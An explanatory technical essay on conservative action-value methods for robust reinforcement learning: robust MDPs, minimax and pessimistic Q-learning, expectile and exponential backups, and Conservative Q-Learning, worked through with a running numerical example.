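# Conservative action-values as a route to robust reinforcement learning

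## Action-values, robustness and robust Markov decision processes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program called the agent learns from feedback to make a sequence of decisions. After each action, the agent's surroundings, called the environment, respond with a new situation and a number called the reward. Over many rounds, the agent adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Researchers have applied this approach to many problems, including board games, robot control, pricing and inventory management.

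An agent usually learns from a simulator or a log of past decisions, and this nominal environment is at best a good copy of the one where it will be used. Robust reinforcement learning studies how to keep performance acceptable when the two differ. Its best-developed theory, the robust Markov decision process, requires the designer to specify in advance the set of environments against which the agent should be safe. Methods based on conservative action-values avoid this requirement by lowering the agent's estimates of how well its actions will turn out.

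### Action-values and the Bellman backup

The standard mathematical model for reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Taking action a in state s yields a reward r(s,a), and the transition probability P(s′|s,a) is the chance that the next state is s′. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it is fifteen steps away and 0.84 if it is seventeen steps away. A policy π is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state.

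The action-value, or Q-value, is the expected discounted sum of rewards after taking a given action in a given state and following the policy from then on:

Q_π(s,a) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | start in s, take a, then follow π ]

An agent with the correct action-values of the best policy would have an easy life, since in every state it would only have to take the action with the largest number. The difficulty is that the definition adds up infinitely many rewards. Bellman's equations reduce it to a single step, because an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads. Turned into an update rule, this is the Bellman backup:

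Q(s,a) ← r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) max_a′ Q(s′,a′)

One starts from any guess and repeatedly applies the rule to every state and action. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ, a property called contraction, so the estimates converge to the same values from any starting guess. At γ = 0.9, 44 sweeps bring the largest error below one per cent of its starting size. The sum over next states in the rule is an ordinary average weighted by the nominal environment's probabilities.

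Most agents do not know those probabilities. They see individual transitions (state, action, reward, next state) and after each one nudge Q(s,a) towards the target r + γ max_a′ Q(s′,a′). When there are too many states for a table, a neural network called the critic produces the estimates, and training minimises the squared difference between its output and the target. The mean is the single number that minimises expected squared error, so a critic trained this way learns the average target and gives no extra weight to bad ones.

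### Two ways for the largest value to mislead

An agent that takes the action with the highest estimated value can choose badly, either because the estimate was inaccurate to begin with or because the environment has changed since the estimate was made.

Murphy illustrates the first failure with a small decision problem. In state A the agent can go right, which gives a reward of 0 and ends the game, or left, which gives a reward of 0 and leads to state B. B has many actions, each with a random reward of mean −0.1 and standard deviation 1, so going left is a mistake. If B has ten actions and the agent has tried each once, the highest reward it has seen will average about 1.44. The backup at A takes this maximum, so the left action gets a large positive value purely by luck. After a hundred tries of each action, the highest of the ten estimated values still averages about 0.05, enough to make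 left look better than right. Several hundred tries of each are needed to bring that average below zero. Murphy calls this the maximisation bias, or the optimizer's curse. It arises because the expected maximum of several noisy estimates is at least as large as the maximum of their expected values.

Double Q-learning, a common remedy for overestimation, keeps two sets of estimates and uses one to pick the action and the other to value it. TD3, a popular algorithm for continuous actions such as motor torques, uses a later variant that trains two critics and puts the smaller of their values into the target. Taking the smaller value is already conservative, in the sense that it deliberately lowers action-values.

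The first failure comes from epistemic uncertainty, which is due to lack of data and shrinks as data accumulate. The second failure can persist however much data the agent has, because an agent can learn the nominal environment perfectly and still do badly when the transition probabilities in use are different. Even a small difference can have a large effect because it applies at every step. Suppose a policy receives a reward of 1 per step until the machine falls over, with γ = 0.99. If the chance of a fall is 0.1 per cent at each step, the policy's value is about 91. If the chance is 2 per cent, the value is about 34. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) warns more generally that values depend on the transition probabilities in a complicated way, and that a policy that does well under the estimated probabilities may not do well under others, even close ones.

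Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, observes that reinforcement learning researchers have traditionally owned their simulators and could generate millions of trajectories at almost no cost, but that the field's successes depend on those simulators being accurate. Generating more trajectories reduces the error from limited sampling but does not correct an inaccurate simulator.

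### A running example

A single decision between two actions is enough to distinguish the two threats. The safe action always yields 5. The risky action yields 10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1, so its mean is 9 − 2 = 7. An ordinary agent takes the risky action, which is the right choice in the nominal environment.

In use, the chance of the bad outcome rises to 0.25, so the risky action is now worth 7.5 − 5 = 2.5, half the safe action's value of 5. If the chance of the bad outcome is p, the risky action is worth 10 − 30p, which is more than the safe action only when p is below 1/6.

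An agent that tried the risky action a million times in the nominal environment would estimate its value at almost exactly 7. Its statistical error would be negligible, but it would still choose wrongly after the change. An agent that trains in the changed environment but tries the risky action only ten times has about a 24 per cent chance of seeing at most one bad outcome. It would then estimate the value at 7 or 10 and also choose wrongly. The mistake is the same, but more tries would correct only the second agent.

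### What can shift

The example changes a transition probability, which is a shift in the dynamics. Such a shift also occurs when a robot carries a heavier load than it did in the simulator, or when a floor has less grip. Observations, executed actions and rewards can shift too. Observations shift when a camera moves out of alignment or a sensor becomes noisier. Executed actions shift when a motor delivers a different torque from the one the agent commanded. Rewards shift when the same outcome is worth more or less than it was in training, as when a price changes.

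These are not equally hard to handle, and they do not all fit the same mathematics. Uncertain rewards are easy to handle. If every reward may turn out lower by up to some fixed amount, the worst case is that all of them are lower by that amount, and subtracting a constant from every reward does not change the ranking of policies. The ranking can change only if the possible loss is larger for some states and actions than for others. *Bootstrapping Expectiles in Reinforcement Learning* (Clavier, Rachelson and colleagues, 2024) likewise describes uncertain rewards as easy to tackle and uncertain transitions as much more difficult.

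A shift in executed actions can be modelled as a shift in dynamics and rewards. If a motor sometimes carries out a neighbouring action instead of the commanded one, the commanded action has different consequences from the agent's perspective, and a set of possible transitions and rewards can include those consequences. Some training methods use this directly by perturbing the agent's actions while it learns.

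A guarantee about altered transitions does not automatically cover errors in what the agent observes. Murphy's general model of an agent separates noise in the world's transitions from noise in the agent's observations. In an ordinary MDP, the policy receives the true state. But an agent with a faulty sensor may mistake one state for another, and the same image, such as one of a door, can come from several places that call for different actions. The task then becomes partially observed.

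### Robust Markov decision processes

A robust MDP replaces the single transition model with an uncertainty set U, the collection of transition or reward models against which the agent is to be protected. The agent then looks for the policy whose worst return over the set is as high as possible:

max over π of min over (r,P) in U of E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | π, r, P ]

Researchers often describe this as a game. The agent chooses a policy, and an adversary, sometimes called Nature, answers with whichever model in the set hurts that policy most. The corresponding robust Bellman backup has the same form as the ordinary one, with a minimum in front:

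Q(s,a) ← min over (r,P) in U(s,a) of [ r + γ Σ_s′ P(s′) max_a′ Q(s′,a′) ]

Here U(s,a) holds the rewards and next-state probabilities that the adversary may use for that one state and action.

In the running example, let the set contain every probability of the bad outcome within ε of 0.1. The adversary picks the largest, so the robust value of the risky action is 10 − 30(0.1 + ε) = 7 − 30ε. At ε = 0.05 this is 5.5, and the agent still takes the risk. Once ε exceeds about 0.067, it switches to the safe action. The set includes the environment the agent will actually meet only when ε is at least 0.15. For ε between about 0.067 and 0.15, the agent makes the right choice but without the guarantee, because the real environment lies outside the set.

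The backup above assumes rectangularity, meaning that the adversary chooses separately for each state and action. Grand-Clément shows that for general sets it can be NP-hard even to decide whether the worst-case return of one fixed policy falls below a given threshold, so no fast general method is known and few researchers expect one. The proof takes the classic problem of deciding whether a network has a round trip that visits every node exactly once and encodes it as a robust evaluation problem. If the sets are rectangular, so that the adversary can pick the transitions out of each state independently of its picks elsewhere, it faces an ordinary MDP for any fixed policy of the agent. Its actions are the available transition probabilities, and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. All the standard MDP results then apply, including contraction. Non-rectangular sets have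 no such contracting robust backups, which *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives as the reason these problems are so hard to work with.

The rectangularity assumption has two forms. Under s-rectangularity, the adversary chooses separately for each state, but its choices for different actions in the same state may be linked. Under sa-rectangularity, a special case, it chooses separately for each state-action pair. The robust backup for action-values needs sa-rectangularity.

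Letting the adversary choose separately for each state or action is convenient, but real changes are often linked. One friction coefficient affects every state at once, while an adversary that chooses separately can combine a slippery floor in one place with a sticky floor in another, which no real room would produce. One of Grand-Clément's examples shows how much this can matter. From a starting state, two actions lead either to a good state, with a reward of 1, or to a bad state, with a reward of 0, and the agent then returns to the start. In one possible world, the first action always reaches the good state and the second always reaches the bad one. In the other world, these outcomes are reversed. At γ = 0.9, an agent that tosses a coin to choose its action at every visit to the start has an expected discounted return of about 2.37 in either world. An agent that tosses the coin only once,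 then repeats the action if it reached the good state and switches if it did not, has an expected return of about 4.29. But if the adversary can choose separately for each action, it can send both to the bad state, a combination that belongs to neither world, and every policy then has a return of zero.

Even if the uncertainty set is rectangular, the designer has to choose its centre, shape and radius. The centre is a nominal model. Many designers have only a log or a simulator that produces samples, and would have to estimate the model's probabilities. The shape depends on how the designer measures the distance between two probability distributions. Grand-Clément lists several common measures, including the largest single difference, the sum of the differences and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and each leads to a different minimisation inside every backup. The radius is how far the adversary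 may move from the nominal model.

The radius of the set is chosen differently for the two threats. If the set is meant to cover sampling error, statistics can help. The radius can be based on confidence intervals around the estimated probabilities, which are narrower where there are more observations. If the resulting set contains the true model with probability 95 per cent, the robust policy achieves its promised worst-case return with at least that probability. If the set is meant to cover a change after training, such as floors becoming more slippery next winter, past observations cannot determine the radius. It is then a judgement about the future, and the guarantee depends on that judgement being right.

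### Lowering the action-values directly

The alternative does not use an uncertainty set. The algorithm trains much as usual, on the nominal environment alone, but computes lower action-values than the ordinary backup would, and a single setting controls how much lower. Clavier and colleagues propose one such method, which replaces the average over next states with an expectile, a generalised mean that weights shortfalls and excesses differently. At level 0.5 the expectile is the ordinary mean, and lower levels give more weight to bad outcomes. Implementing this requires only a different loss function for the critic. Clavier and colleagues hope that adjusting the expectile level can both replace the second critic that TD3 trains to counter overestimation and make the agent more robust when the transitions change. Other methods keep the average and subtract a penalty where data are scarce.

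A method can have an uncertainty set even if the designer never writes one down. For expectiles and some related rules, lowering the value is mathematically equivalent to guarding against a particular set of altered probabilities. The designer still chooses the shape of this set by choosing the rule, and its size by setting the parameter that controls how conservative the rule is.

Lowering both action-values by the same amount does not change the agent's choice. In the running example, subtracting 3 from each leaves 4 for the risky action and 2 for the safe one, so the agent still picks the risky one. The method has to lower the risky action's value by over 2 more than the safe action's, using only experience from the nominal environment, where the bad outcome occurs one time in ten. The spread of outcomes there gives a basis for doing this, but scarcity of data does not once the agent has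 tried the risky action often enough.

How conservative the agent should be depends on what the designer expects. If the probability of the bad outcome stays at 0.1, an agent that plays safe gives up an expected reward of 2 per decision. If it rises to 0.25, the same agent gains 2.5. A designer who cares about the average result should prefer the safe action only if the probability of this rise is above about 44 per cent, while one who cares about the worst case should prefer it as soon as the rise is a serious possibility.

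## Backups that give bad outcomes extra weight

The ordinary Bellman backup averages over next states and assumes that the agent will take the best action in whichever one it reaches. Researchers have made the backup conservative by changing either of these steps, giving extra weight to bad next states or to bad next actions. Most of these rules have one adjustable parameter that sets how much extra weight the bad outcomes get.

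### The worst outcome so far

Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, warned that the expected value can be a treacherous guide to decisions. He proposed that the agent should look for the policy with the best worst-case total, which is the minimax criterion. His algorithm is a counterpart to Q-learning called Q̂-learning. Heger worked with costs, but García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the update in terms of rewards:

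Q̂(s,a) ← min( Q̂(s,a), r + γ max_a′ Q̂(s′,a′) )

The estimate drops whenever a transition gives a lower target and never rises, so it has to start high. The update does not depend on how often an outcome occurs. In the running example, the risky action's estimate falls to −20 the first time the bad outcome happens and stays there, whether the chance of that outcome is 0.1 or 0.25. This protects the agent against any change in the probabilities of outcomes it has already met, but not against too little data. If the chance is 0.1, there is a 35 per cent probability that the bad outcome has not occurred after ten tries of the risky action, and the estimate is then 10, which is higher than the true mean of 7.

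García and Fernández reproduce an example of Heger's in which minimax looks sensible. One policy has an expected return of 311 + 2γ and a worst case of 44 + 2γ. Another always returns 310 + 2γ. A minimax agent chooses the second, giving up 1 on average to gain 266 in the worst case. But it would make the same choice if the first policy averaged 3,000, because minimax compares only worst cases. Mihatsch and Neuneier (2002), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, say worst-case control is typically too restrictive, and Chris Gaskett reached a similar view from his 2003 tests of Q̂-learning.

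Q̂-learning has no parameter that makes it less pessimistic. Heger also suggested a criterion that has one, in which the agent ignores the worst returns if their total probability is below a threshold. A threshold of 0 gives minimax, and a threshold close to 1 leaves only the best outcome. An action's value can jump as the threshold changes. In the running example, the risky action is worth −20 with any threshold below 0.1 and 10 with a threshold just above it. The second value is higher than the action's mean return because the agent ignores the only bad outcome.

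### Mixing the best and worst next action

Gaskett's own method, β-pessimistic Q-learning, changes what the agent assumes about its next action. The target becomes

r + γ [ (1−β) max_a′ Q(s′,a′) + β min_a′ Q(s′,a′) ]

where β, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the worst next action. At β = 0 this is ordinary Q-learning. At β = 1 the target assumes that every action after the current one will be the worst available.

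At β = 1, Gaskett's update assumes the worst next action but still averages over random outcomes. It therefore differs from Heger's minimax algorithm, which uses the worst possible outcome of each action, although García and Fernández describe the two as the same. In the running example, the agent makes only one decision, so there is no next action for β to affect, and the risky action keeps its value of 7 at every setting of β.

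A case with a second choice shows what β does. Suppose an agent can move either to a state beside a cliff or to a state on a safe path, with no rewards on the way and no discounting. Beside the cliff, one action is worth 10 and the other, stepping off, is worth −20. On the safe path the two actions are worth 5 and 4. Writing k for the weight on the worst action, the targets are:

- cliff: (1−k)·10 + k·(−20) = 10 − 30k
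- safe path: (1−k)·5 + k·4 = 5 − k

At k = 0 the cliff route has the higher value, 10 compared with 5 for the safe path. At k = 0.1 it is still higher, 7 compared with 4.9. The two values are equal at k = 5/29, or about 0.17, and above that the safe path is higher. At k = 1 the safe path has a value of 4 and the cliff route −20.

The rule lowers each state's value by k times the gap between its best and worst actions. That gap is 30 beside the cliff and 1 on the safe path, so the rule steers the agent away from places where a single wrong move is much worse than the best one. It does so even when every action has only one possible outcome. Heger's update would change nothing then, because there would be no worse outcome to consider.

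### Who takes control

In Gaskett's formula, β only sets a compromise between two extremes. *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains* (Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues, 2019) gives the same weight a concrete meaning. The paper considers systems such as power grids and transport networks, where an attack on a component or a component failure is rare but can do great damage. An agent in such a system should not have to experience attacks to learn about them.

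Their κ-operator assumes that someone or something else may be in control in the next state. The designer lists the possible controllers, including the agent itself, and gives the probability p(σ|s) that controller σ is in charge in state s. The value of a state is then an average over controllers:

V(s) = Σ_σ p(σ|s) Σ_a σ(a|s) Q(s,a)

The simplest list has two entries. With probability 1 − κ the agent is in control and takes its best action. With probability κ an attacker is in control and takes the worst action available to the agent. At κ = 0 there is no attacker, and at κ = 1 the attacker makes every decision after the current one. This gives Gaskett's target again, with κ in place of β. The flip at 0.17 now means that the cliff route is the better choice only if the chance of losing control beside the cliff is below about 17 per cent, and a designer can argue about whether it is.

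The threshold depends on how the controller fails. In a random failure, a faulty controller picks either action with equal probability, so the cliff target is 10 − 15k and the safe one is 5 − 0.5k. The safe path is then better only when k exceeds 10/29, or about 0.34, which is twice the threshold for attacks.

The agent's own exploration can also count as a danger. Klima and colleagues apply the operator to Expected SARSA, a relative of Q-learning that values the next state by the actions the agent actually takes there, including random exploratory ones. If the agent explores at random 10 per cent of the time, the cliff state is worth only 8.5 even without an attacker, and the flip moves down to about 0.13.

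These probabilities apply at every step, so even small values have a large effect over many steps. An agent with a 1 per cent chance of losing control at each step has only about a 37 per cent chance of keeping control for 100 steps. A designer who estimates attacks per mission therefore has to convert that number to a per-step probability before using it as κ.

Klima and colleagues prove that, for any fixed κ, both of their single-agent methods converge to values that are optimal under the assumed attacks. For Expected SARSA, the proof also requires a fixed exploration rate, though they conjecture that the result also holds when exploration fades out. If κ shrinks to zero during training, the values converge to those of the ordinary problem, provided that exploration also fades out for Expected SARSA. Both proofs require finite numbers of states and actions.

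Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, reach the same kind of criterion from robotics. In their probabilistic action-robust MDP, an adversary takes over with probability α at each step and performs the worst possible action. They have in mind abrupt interruptions such as a sudden push. At α = 0 the problem is an ordinary MDP, and at α = 1 the agent has no influence at all. With finitely many actions, the optimal values satisfy

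V(s) = (1−α) max_a Q(s,a) + α min_a Q(s,a)

which is once more the mixture of best and worst. The three methods differ mainly in how their designers justify the number and what they build around it.

Tessler and colleagues prove that some fixed, non-random policy is always optimal in this game, even though randomness often helps against an adversary who can exploit predictable moves. This is because the agent's choice appears only in the formula's first term and the adversary's only in the second, so neither can gain by anticipating the other. Tessler and colleagues also show that the criterion is a special case of a robust MDP. Its uncertainty set consists of models in which a fraction α of each transition and reward comes from some other policy's actions, so the designer specifies the whole set by choosing α.

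A minimum is easy to compute over two actions but harder over the continuous range of commands that a robot's motors can take. Tessler and colleagues therefore represent the adversary by its own policy and improve the two policies in turn. In each round, they find the agent's best response to the current adversary by solving an ordinary MDP, then move the adversary's policy a fraction η of the way towards the most harmful action. Each round multiplies the bound on the error by 1 − η + γη. At γ = 0.9, full steps (η = 1) shrink the bound as fast as ordinary Bellman sweeps, while steps of η = 0.1 need about ten times as many rounds for the same reduction. Tessler and colleagues expect the smaller steps to be less sensitive to errors, but leave the analysis for future work.

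Their second criterion lets the adversary alter every command a little. The motor executes (1−α)a + αā, where a is the agent's command and ā is the adversary's. Commands range from −1 to 1, so if α = 0.25, the agent commands 0.8 and the adversary commands −1, the motor executes 0.35. The effect resembles a constant force, such as the pull of an unexpectedly heavy load. The extremes are the same as before, but here randomness can help the agent. Suppose that α = 0.5 and the reward is the size of the executed command, regardless of its sign. The adversary can cancel any fixed command, leaving a reward of 0. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between −1 and 1 earns 0.5 on average, whatever the adversary does, because the adversary cannot see the result of the toss.

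All of these rules guard against shifts in the executed actions, but they do little when the agent's chosen actions are carried out correctly and bad random outcomes have become more likely.

### The expectile backup

For that threat, the backup has to change how it averages over next states. The expectile method of Clavier and colleagues, called ExpectRL, does this. For a random outcome X and a level τ between 0 and 1, the expectile is the number m that minimises the expected value of an asymmetric squared loss:

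- τ (X − m)² when X is above m
- (1−τ) (X − m)² when X is below m

At τ = 0.3, for example, a shortfall has weight 0.7 and an excess has weight 0.3, so m is below the mean. Where the derivative is zero, τ times the average excess above m equals (1 − τ) times the average shortfall below m.

For the risky action in the running example, this balance is

τ · 0.9 · (10 − m) = (1−τ) · 0.1 · (m + 20)

which gives m = (11τ − 2) / (0.1 + 0.8τ). At τ = 0.5 the value is 7, as it should be. At τ = 0.4 it is 5.71 and the agent still takes the risk. At τ = 0.3 it is 3.82, below the safe action's 5. The safe action always yields 5, so its expectile is 5 at every level, and the choice flips at τ = 5/14, or about 0.357.

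The level τ sets how unequally the rule weights bad and good surprises. As τ approaches 0, the expectile approaches the worst possible outcome, which is Heger's minimax value. At 0.5 it is the ordinary average. Levels above 0.5 give good surprises more weight, and near 1 the expectile is close to the best possible outcome. Clavier and colleagues use levels from 0.2 to 0.5 and describe a way to choose among them automatically during training.

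When there are only two outcomes the level has a simple interpretation. It multiplies the odds of the bad one by (1−τ)/τ. At τ = 0.3 that factor is 7/3, which turns a probability of 0.1 into about 0.21, and 10 − 30 × 0.206 is again 3.82. At τ = 0.25 the factor is 3 and the probability becomes 0.25, exactly the changed environment of the running example. (The general version of this is a set of altered probabilities.)

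The odds calculation also shows that moderate expectile levels can account for bad outcomes becoming two to four times as likely, but give values that are much too high when a very rare outcome becomes many times more likely. In the earlier example of the machine that can fall over, the value drops from about 91 to about 34 when the chance of a fall rises from 0.1 to 2 per cent per step. An expectile at level 0.3 treats the original chance as if it were 0.23 per cent, and gives a value of about 81. The designer would need a level of about 0.047 to get a value of 34, well below the range that Clavier and colleagues use.

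ExpectRL multiplies the critic's usual squared error by τ when the target r + γQ(s′,π(s′)) is above the estimate and by 1 − τ when it is below. This takes about one line of code, and the rest of the algorithm can stay the same. Clavier and colleagues define the loss for the outcome minus the estimate, but print it for the critic as the estimate minus the target. Copying the printed version literally would swap the weights, so at τ = 0.3 the risky action would have a value of 8.64 instead of 3.82.

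An earlier method by Mihatsch and Neuneier, as García and Fernández describe it, gave more weight to transitions that turned out worse than average and less to those that turned out better. If the weights are 1 + β for the worse transitions and 1 − β for the better ones, the estimates converge to the expectile of level (1−β)/2, so β = 0.4 corresponds to τ = 0.3. Implicit Q-learning, an offline reinforcement learning method, uses the same loss but takes a high expectile over actions to approximate the value of the best one, whereas ExpectRL takes a low expectile over next states.

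García and Fernández object that this kind of transformation loses the true long-term value of the actions. The objection is fair, because even after a million tries, an expectile critic at level 0.3 assigns a value of 3.82 to an action that earns 7 on average in the nominal environment. The value is useful for choosing between actions but not for forecasting reward, so an operator who needs a forecast has to train a second critic in the ordinary way.

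If an action in a given state always leads to the same next state, as in a perfectly predictable simulator, the outcomes have no spread and the exact expectile backup is identical to the ordinary one at every level. In practice, a critic's targets also vary because its own estimates are imperfect and keep changing. The loss does not distinguish this variation from spread in the outcomes, so it lowers the value in response to both.

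### Why the backup still converges

Clavier and colleagues prove that repeated backups still converge when an expectile replaces the average, even though an expectile, unlike an average, is not linear. Their proof uses only two properties of expectiles: raising some of the outcomes never lowers the expectile, and adding a constant to every outcome adds the same constant to it.

If v₁ and v₂ are two guesses at the state values, and d is the largest difference between them in any state, then v₁ is nowhere above v₂ + d. The first property implies that the expectile of v₁ is at most the expectile of v₂ + d, and the second implies that the expectile of v₂ + d equals the expectile of v₂ plus d. The backup multiplies each expectile by γ and adds the same reward to both, so the new v₁ exceeds the new v₂ by at most γd. Swapping the two guesses gives the same bound in the other direction. Taking the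 best action afterwards cannot widen the gap, because the maximum also has both properties. Each sweep therefore reduces the largest difference to at most γ times its previous value, as in the ordinary backup.

The operator is a contraction at every level, but it is no longer conservative above level 0.5. Clavier and colleagues say that it stops being a contraction above 0.5, which their own argument does not support.

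The same reasoning covers Heger's minimum over outcomes and the mixture of best and worst actions, but not every plausible rule. Suppose a backup subtracted half a standard deviation from the mean. An action that always leads to 0 would be worth 0. If its outcome then improved to 10 one time in ten, the mean would be 1 and the standard deviation 3, so the rule would give −0.5. The rule lowers the action's value even though the action has improved. This violates the first property, so the convergence proof no longer applies.

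### Exponential risk

Economists and control theorists have long used another way of weighting bad outcomes, based on the exponential function. The exponential or entropic value of a random outcome X is

−(1/λ) log E[ exp(−λX) ]

where λ is above 0. (García and Fernández write the formula with the opposite sign, so that it is risk-averse when their parameter is negative.) The exponential grows very quickly for bad outcomes, so they dominate the average inside the logarithm. Used in a backup, this gives

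Q(s,a) ← r(s,a) − (γ/λ) log Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) exp( −λ max_a′ Q(s′,a′) )

As λ approaches 0, the rule approaches the ordinary average, and as λ grows without limit, it approaches the value of the worst next state. The rule has both properties used in the convergence argument, so it is also a contraction.

In the running example, the risky action is worth 4.02 at λ = 0.05 and −0.68 at λ = 0.1, and the choice flips at about λ = 0.037. The effect of a given λ depends on the units of the reward. If the designer multiplies every reward by 100, perhaps by counting cents instead of dollars, λ must be 100 times smaller to keep the choices the same. An expectile level needs no such adjustment, because multiplying all the outcomes by a positive number multiplies their expectile by the same number.

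For small λ the exponential value is close to the mean minus λ/2 times the variance. García and Fernández conclude that methods of this kind equate risk with variance, and so are unsuitable where a policy with small variance can still be very dangerous. This criticism applies to the approximation, but much less to the full formula. A one-in-ten-thousand chance of losing 100 has a variance of only about 1. At λ = 0.1 the approximation gives this gamble a value of −0.06, while the exact exponential value is about −11.6. The exact rule may even be too sensitive to rare losses.

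The more serious difficulties are practical. Ordinary Q-learning works because each observed transition gives a fair sample of the average target. The exponential value is the logarithm of an average, which cannot be learned from single samples in the same way. Applying the formula to one target y gives back y, so moving the estimate towards such samples produces the ordinary mean. Mihatsch and Neuneier complained that there was no obvious way to turn the criterion into a model-free algorithm, although Vivek Borkar derived a version of Q-learning for finite problems at around the same time. An agent can average the exponentials and then take the logarithm, but a few bad outcomes then dominate the estimate. At λ = 0.1, one outcome of −20 contributes about as much to the sum as twenty outcomes of 10.

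Discounting causes a different problem because it scales a reward that arrives t steps later, along with its variation, by γ to the power t. To optimise the exponential value of the whole discounted return, the effective λ has to shrink at the same rate, halving about every 69 steps at γ = 0.99. The best policy may then take a risk late in an episode that it would refuse in the same state at the start. Keeping λ fixed in the backup avoids this, but the agent no longer optimises the exponential value of its discounted return. The conflict disappears without discounting, and Su, Hau and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Total-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, regard risk-averse total-reward MDPs as a promising framework for undiscounted problems.

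## Penalties and lower bounds that depend on the data

An expectile or exponential backup lowers an action's value because the action's outcomes vary, no matter how much data the agent has. Other methods lower the value because the agent has too little data about the action. These methods come mainly from offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed dataset, such as hospital records or transaction logs, and cannot try actions itself.

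Learning offline makes the maximisation bias much more harmful. An agent that can act in its environment will soon try an action it overrates, receive less reward than predicted and correct the estimate. An offline agent never gets that correction, and each backup passes the error on to earlier states. The worst errors tend to occur at actions missing from the data, where the critic can only extrapolate. Rawat recounts a 2019 experiment by Scott Fujimoto and colleagues in which standard algorithms trained on a static dataset did worse than the mediocre policy that produced it, and the gap widened as the dataset grew.

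The general remedy is to subtract a penalty Γ(s,a) that is large where data are scarce. In pessimistic value iteration, an algorithm that Rawat describes for tasks with a fixed number of steps, the penalty is proportional to 1/√N(s,a), where N(s,a) is the number of times action a appears in the data for state s. Suppose the penalty is 10/√N and the data contain a risky action 10 times and a safe one 100 times, with average rewards of 7 and 5. The penalized values are 7 − 3.16 = 3.84 for the risky action and 5 − 1 = 4 for the safe one, so the agent chooses the safe action. With 100 times as much data, the values are 6.68 and 4.9, and the agent chooses the risky action.

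Counting visits works for small tables, but a robot that learns from camera images almost never sees exactly the same state twice. Researchers have therefore looked for penalties that a neural network can learn without counting.

### The loss in Conservative Q-Learning

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, put the penalty into the critic's training loss. Let b(a|s) be the share of the records from state s that contain action a, and let μ(a|s) be the probability that the current policy takes that action. Let y(s,a) be the ordinary backup, computed from the previous round's values. The critic of Conservative Q-Learning, or CQL, minimises

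c · ( E[ Q(s,a) | s from the data, a from μ ] − E[ Q(s,a) | s and a from the data ] ) + ½ E[ (Q(s,a) − y(s,a))² | s and a from the data ]

Minimising the first average lowers the values of actions the current policy favours. The second average has a minus sign, so minimising the loss raises the values of actions in the data. The third term, the squared error, is the usual critic loss. The number c, which Kumar and colleagues write as α, sets the strength of the first two terms relative to the third. After each round of critic training, the policy shifts towards the actions with the highest values, and μ changes with it.

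If the critic is a table with a separate entry for each state and action, the loss has an exact minimum. The part that involves one entry Q(s,a) is

c (μ − b) Q + ½ b (Q − y)²

where μ and b are the two probabilities of that action. Setting the derivative to zero gives c(μ − b) + b(Q − y) = 0, and dividing by b gives the update:

Q(s,a) = y(s,a) − c ( μ(a|s)/b(a|s) − 1 )

The penalty lowers an action's value if the current policy takes it more often than it appears in the data, and raises the value if the policy takes it less often. If the policy matches the data exactly, the penalty is zero everywhere. Subtracting the penalty has the same effect as changing the reward by that amount, which is why offline conservatism is equivalent to guarding against uncertain rewards.

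The formula fails for an action that never appears in the data. Then b is zero, so the squared error no longer constrains the action's value, and the first term can lower it without limit. Kumar and colleagues assume in their proofs that every action appears in the data for every recorded state.

The version of CQL that Kumar and colleagues test most replaces the first average with log Σ_a exp Q(s,a), a smooth approximation of the maximum. This amounts to using a μ that takes each action with probability proportional to exp Q(s,a). If two actions have values of 7 and 5, this policy takes the first 88 per cent of the time. Kumar and colleagues say the change takes about 20 lines of code on top of a standard algorithm.

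### One update of the running example

Suppose that 20 per cent of the records contain the risky action and that the current policy always takes it. The backups are the two means, 7 and 5. One CQL update gives

- risky: 7 − c(1/0.2 − 1) = 7 − 4c
- safe: 5 − c(0/0.8 − 1) = 5 + c

The values are equal at c = 0.4, where both are 5.4. Above that, the safe action has the higher value. If 80 per cent of the records contain the risky action, its value is 7 − 0.25c, and the two values are not equal until c = 1.6, where both are 6.6. In general, they are equal at c = 2b, where b is the risky action's share of the data.

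The chance of losing 20 affects these numbers only through the mean of 7. An action that yielded exactly 7 every time would receive the same penalty, because the penalty depends on coverage, not on danger. The update can even push the agent towards the risky action. If 80 per cent of the records contain that action and the current policy always chooses the safe one, the safe action gets a value of 5 − 4c and the risky one gets 7 + c.

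More data do not change this at a fixed c. The penalty is the same for two risky actions in ten records as for 200,000 in a million, because the share is 20 per cent in both. A count-based penalty would be over 300 times smaller in the larger dataset.

A single update is also not the end of training. Once the policy moves to the safe action, μ moves too, and the next update penalises the safe action instead. Kumar and colleagues show what the method optimises overall: the policy's return in a model estimated from the data, minus a charge for differing from the data. In state s the charge is c times

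D(s) = Σ_a μ(a|s) ( μ(a|s)/b(a|s) − 1 )

For a single decision with 20 per cent risky records, the best policy by this measure takes the risky action with probability 0.2 + 0.16/c, capped at 1. This is 60 per cent at c = 0.4 and 30 per cent at c = 1.6. As c grows, the probability approaches the risky action's share of the data (20 per cent here, or 80 per cent with 80 per cent risky records), so a very conservative CQL agent imitates whoever collected the data.

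CQL's penalty can still give some protection against danger if the data come from careful operators. Operators who know that an action sometimes ends badly will tend to avoid it, so it will be rare in their records and CQL will penalise it heavily. The caution comes from the operators, and data from reckless ones would have the opposite effect.

### What the lower bound covers

Kumar and colleagues prove that CQL gives a lower bound on the policy's expected value in each state, which is the average of the action-values weighted by the policy's probabilities. They do not claim a lower bound on every action-value, because CQL can overestimate some of them. In the running example, with c = 0.4 and 20 per cent risky records, CQL gives the safe action a value of 5.4, above its true value of 5. The policy that always takes the risky action also has a CQL value of 5.4, but its true value is 7, so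 the bound on the policy's value holds.

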